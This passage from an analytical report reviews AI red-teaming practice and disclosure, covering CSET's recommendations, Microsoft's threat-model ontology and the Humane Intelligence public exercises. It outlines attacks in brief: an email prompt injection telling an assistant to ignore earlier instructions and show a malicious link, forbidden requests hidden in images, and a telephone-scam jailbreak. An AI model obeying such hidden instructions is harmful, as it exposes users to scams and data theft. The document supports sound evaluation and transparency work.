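Feffer and colleagues mostly ask organisers to explain their choices. In its account of the December 2024 workshop, CSET (2025) also recommends changes to the tests themselves:

- **Measurement:** If the aim is to test a model's safeguards, testers could always try a version without safeguards as well, and compare the two. They could also measure how far a prompt has to change, character by character or word by word, before it gets past the safeguards on different versions of a model.
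- **Scope:** Testers could examine a whole system, such as an app that exchanges data with a search engine, and repeat the exercise regularly. A developer could supplement it with a limited release to a small group of users, whose behaviour would show testers what people actually do with the model. Organisers could also try listing the few things a model may do, in place of the many things it may not.
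- **Shared practice:** A standards body such as NIST could collect and publish the best methods for common kinds of test.
- **Incentives:** Governments could make developers liable for harm their models cause, or start with narrower rules, for instance to protect children.

CSET sees problems with liability. The harm done by a model's output is hard to quantify, and a company that tests more thoroughly because it fears a lawsuit does not have to disclose how it tests.

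Comparing the model with an unprotected version is the most useful of these suggestions, because it would help explain a low success rate. If testers rarely get dangerous chemistry advice from either version, the model may be weak at chemistry. If they get it only from the unprotected version, the safeguards are probably blocking it. Outside testers usually need the developer's help to make this comparison.

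CSET's later guide to choosing red-teaming software, *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, examined 23 resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. More than half of those 18 used an AI model to judge the replies. None had a built-in way for people to score replies during the test, and the guide found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI judges were. It therefore asks organisers how they will ensure their results are accurate, which the question bank does not ask as directly.

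The guide also explains why a single percentage is a poor substitute for a report. It notes that aggregate figures are now a main feature of most red-teaming reports, and cites as an example the red-teaming section of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's document on that model's testing and risks. Such figures make comparison easy, but they hide the variation between individual prompts and replies, and a reader who doubts the judge can't use them to check its decisions.

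### One structure for very different tests

A common list of questions would be of little use if exercises differed too much to share one. The best evidence that they can comes from Microsoft. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that the company's AI red team, which dates from 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The team describes what it finds with a threat-model ontology, a fixed set of categories and the relations between them:

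- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person the testers imitate, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the broad stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage, and the steps someone would need to repeat it.
- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that could follow.

Suppose an AI assistant summarises a person's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show a malicious link. The assistant is the system, the scammer is the actor and the hidden text is the technique. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they read. The impact depends on the link, which might install harmful software or steal data.

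Microsoft's team applies these categories to five of its own tests.

| Test | Actor | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put forbidden requests in an image for a model that reads pictures | Adversarial user | Too little safety training | Illegal content |
| Connect a language model to speech software to run a telephone scam | Scammer | Too little safety training | Someone falls for the scam |
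| Talk to a chatbot as a person in distress | Distressed user | Poor safety training | Harm to the user's mental health |
| Ask an image generator for people at work without stating their sex | Average user | Bias in the model | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |
| Send a malicious file to a video-processing application | Adversarial user | An out-of-date component that lets outsiders send requests through the server | The attacker gains access to internal resources |

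Only the last of these would look familiar to a traditional security tester, and two involve no attack. Yet the same few categories describe them all, which weakens the argument that red teaming covers too many activities for a shared structure, at least within one organisation.

The evidence is limited because the team chose the five examples, which are a small part of its work, and a few labels fit badly. It lists "defense evasion" as a tactic in the test with the distressed user, although such a user isn't trying to evade anything. It labels the first test prompt injection and the second a jailbreak, although testers in both used a prompt to get past the model's safety training. If one team has trouble applying the labels consistently, several companies would probably have more.

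The categories also describe an attack but omit most details of the exercise around it, such as the number of testers, the hours they worked and the attempts that failed. An organisation could use the categories to answer the question bank's questions about the threat model, but not its other questions.

CSET's guide sets out threat models in a similar way, with columns for the AI system, what it can do, the people involved, the vulnerability, the later effects and a possible defence. Like Microsoft, CSET uses the example of an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in email, so it may have borrowed from Microsoft. Even so, a second organisation found much the same categories useful. Microsoft's team considers how to standardise reports an open question. It offers its ontology as a step towards an answer and encourages others to take the parts they need, because a single framework is often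 too restrictive.

### Two published accounts

Microsoft's report describes a company testing its own products. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in late 2024. The exercises were meant to address two criticisms of red teaming inside companies. One is that it covers too few harms, partly because the teams aren't diverse enough. The other is that standard lists of risks are too general to fit local values and ways of speaking.

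The first exercise was online, part of a NIST pilot programme, and open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers drew testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. There, two teams attacked office software from four organisations and judged whether a NIST list of AI risks helped them. The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for bias in nine countries and languages.

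The table below applies the question bank to both documents. It combines access and methods and adds a row for other evaluations. The ratings are judgements about two chosen texts, and another reader might change several. Neither Feffer and colleagues nor the organisers supplied them.

| Subject | *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* | Kennedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target artifact | Partly: kind of system, but no product or version in the five examples | Partly: kind of system, but no names or versions |
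| Threat model | Fully, for five examples | Partly: harms, but no description of an attacker |
| Specific weakness | Partly: general advice on choosing, but no acceptable level of risk | Partly: source of the scenarios, but no acceptable level of risk |
| Success criteria | Not at all | Partly: aims, but no rule for judging a reply |
| Team composition | Partly: skills needed, but no team for any one test | Partly: how people qualified, with numbers for two exercises |
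| Resources available | Not at all | Partly: dates only |
| Instructions | Partly: an outline for tests with distressed users | Partly: a summary of the tasks |
| Access and methods | Fully, for five examples | Partly: a testing interface at one event |
| Automated tools | Fully | Not at all |
| Reports and their readers | Not at all | Not at all |
| Resources used | Not at all | Not at all |
| Success by the criteria | Partly: findings in three of five examples, but no criteria | Not at all |
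| Mitigation | Partly: a fix in one of five examples | Not at all |
| Other evaluations | Partly: a mention of separate benchmark tests | Not at all |

Microsoft's team reports most fully on how an attack works and much less fully on results. It explains that the video application used an old component, how a malicious file could exploit it, and how the service updated the component and isolated it from the network. For the image generator, the team prints four sample pictures but no totals by gender. For the distress test, it describes what testers said to the chatbot but not how well the chatbot responded.

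Kennedy and colleagues at least partly answer every question about planning and running the exercises except the one about automated tools, but they answer none of the questions about what happened afterwards. They mention "scientifically significant results" from the conference exercise but do not report any. Their text is a short summary of a conference presentation, so the speakers may have given the results in the presentation itself, and separate reports on individual exercises may contain more.

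Neither document gives the hours, money or computing power that any exercise used. That is the first item in Feffer and colleagues' minimum.

The conference exercise also shows why organisers should explain what they withhold. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that participants found 139 new ways round AI safeguards, but that the results never became public, reportedly for political reasons. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the testers' report was never published. The participant notes that this was January 2025, when the US government changed hands, and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions".

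The timing makes political pressure plausible but doesn't prove it. Accounts also differ on basic facts about the event. The Decoder reports around 40 testers and places the exercise within NIST's programme, while Kennedy and colleagues mention only the pool of 30 and an "undisclosed" government partner. A one-page public statement of who ran the exercise, who took part and why the report was on hold would have settled most of these questions without revealing any of the 139 attacks.

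### What organisers can safely publish

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. Publishing a working attack on a product helps people who want to misuse it. CSET adds that even revealing how a company looks for weaknesses may expose proprietary information or create a security risk. Full reports also take staff time, and Microsoft's team would have had to write more than 80 of them by October 2024. Feffer and colleagues accept that releasing all the data from an exercise could overwhelm readers.

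Ren and colleagues note that organisations have strong incentives not to disclose results that could embarrass them. A company that reports many failures may look worse than a rival that reports none, even if it found them only because it tested more thoroughly.

Most of these objections apply to the attacks and the model's replies, and much less to the scope of the exercise, the team or the time it took. A company could state, for example, that six security specialists and two doctors spent 200 hours testing a medical chatbot before its release, only in English. That would take a few minutes to write and wouldn't tell an attacker how to word a prompt. In a small field such as biosecurity, where a description of the team might identify its members, the company could give their professions and leave out their employers.

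Listing the untested areas is the hardest part of this to defend, since an attacker who read the statement might start with the untested languages. But Microsoft's team says that most models are currently cheap to jailbreak, so an attacker could try those languages without being told. A hospital in Brazil considering the chatbot would gain more from the warning than an attacker would. If a gap was unusually dangerous, the company could test that area before publishing.

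The concern about reputation is harder to address while disclosure is voluntary. If every developer had to report its testers' hours alongside their findings, readers could see when a long list of failures came from a long test. Regulators don't always ask for such reports. *Red teaming for Gen AI harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, ends its four-step outline with acting on the findings and "potentially publishing the results".

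Organisers can sometimes publish the attacks as well. Microsoft's team described the flaw in the video application after the service had fixed it, without naming the product. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a medical event whose organisers went further. They seated at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table, then produced a dataset of the prompts and people's judgements of the replies for other researchers to use. They contrast this with industry-sponsored exercises, whose results need not become public.
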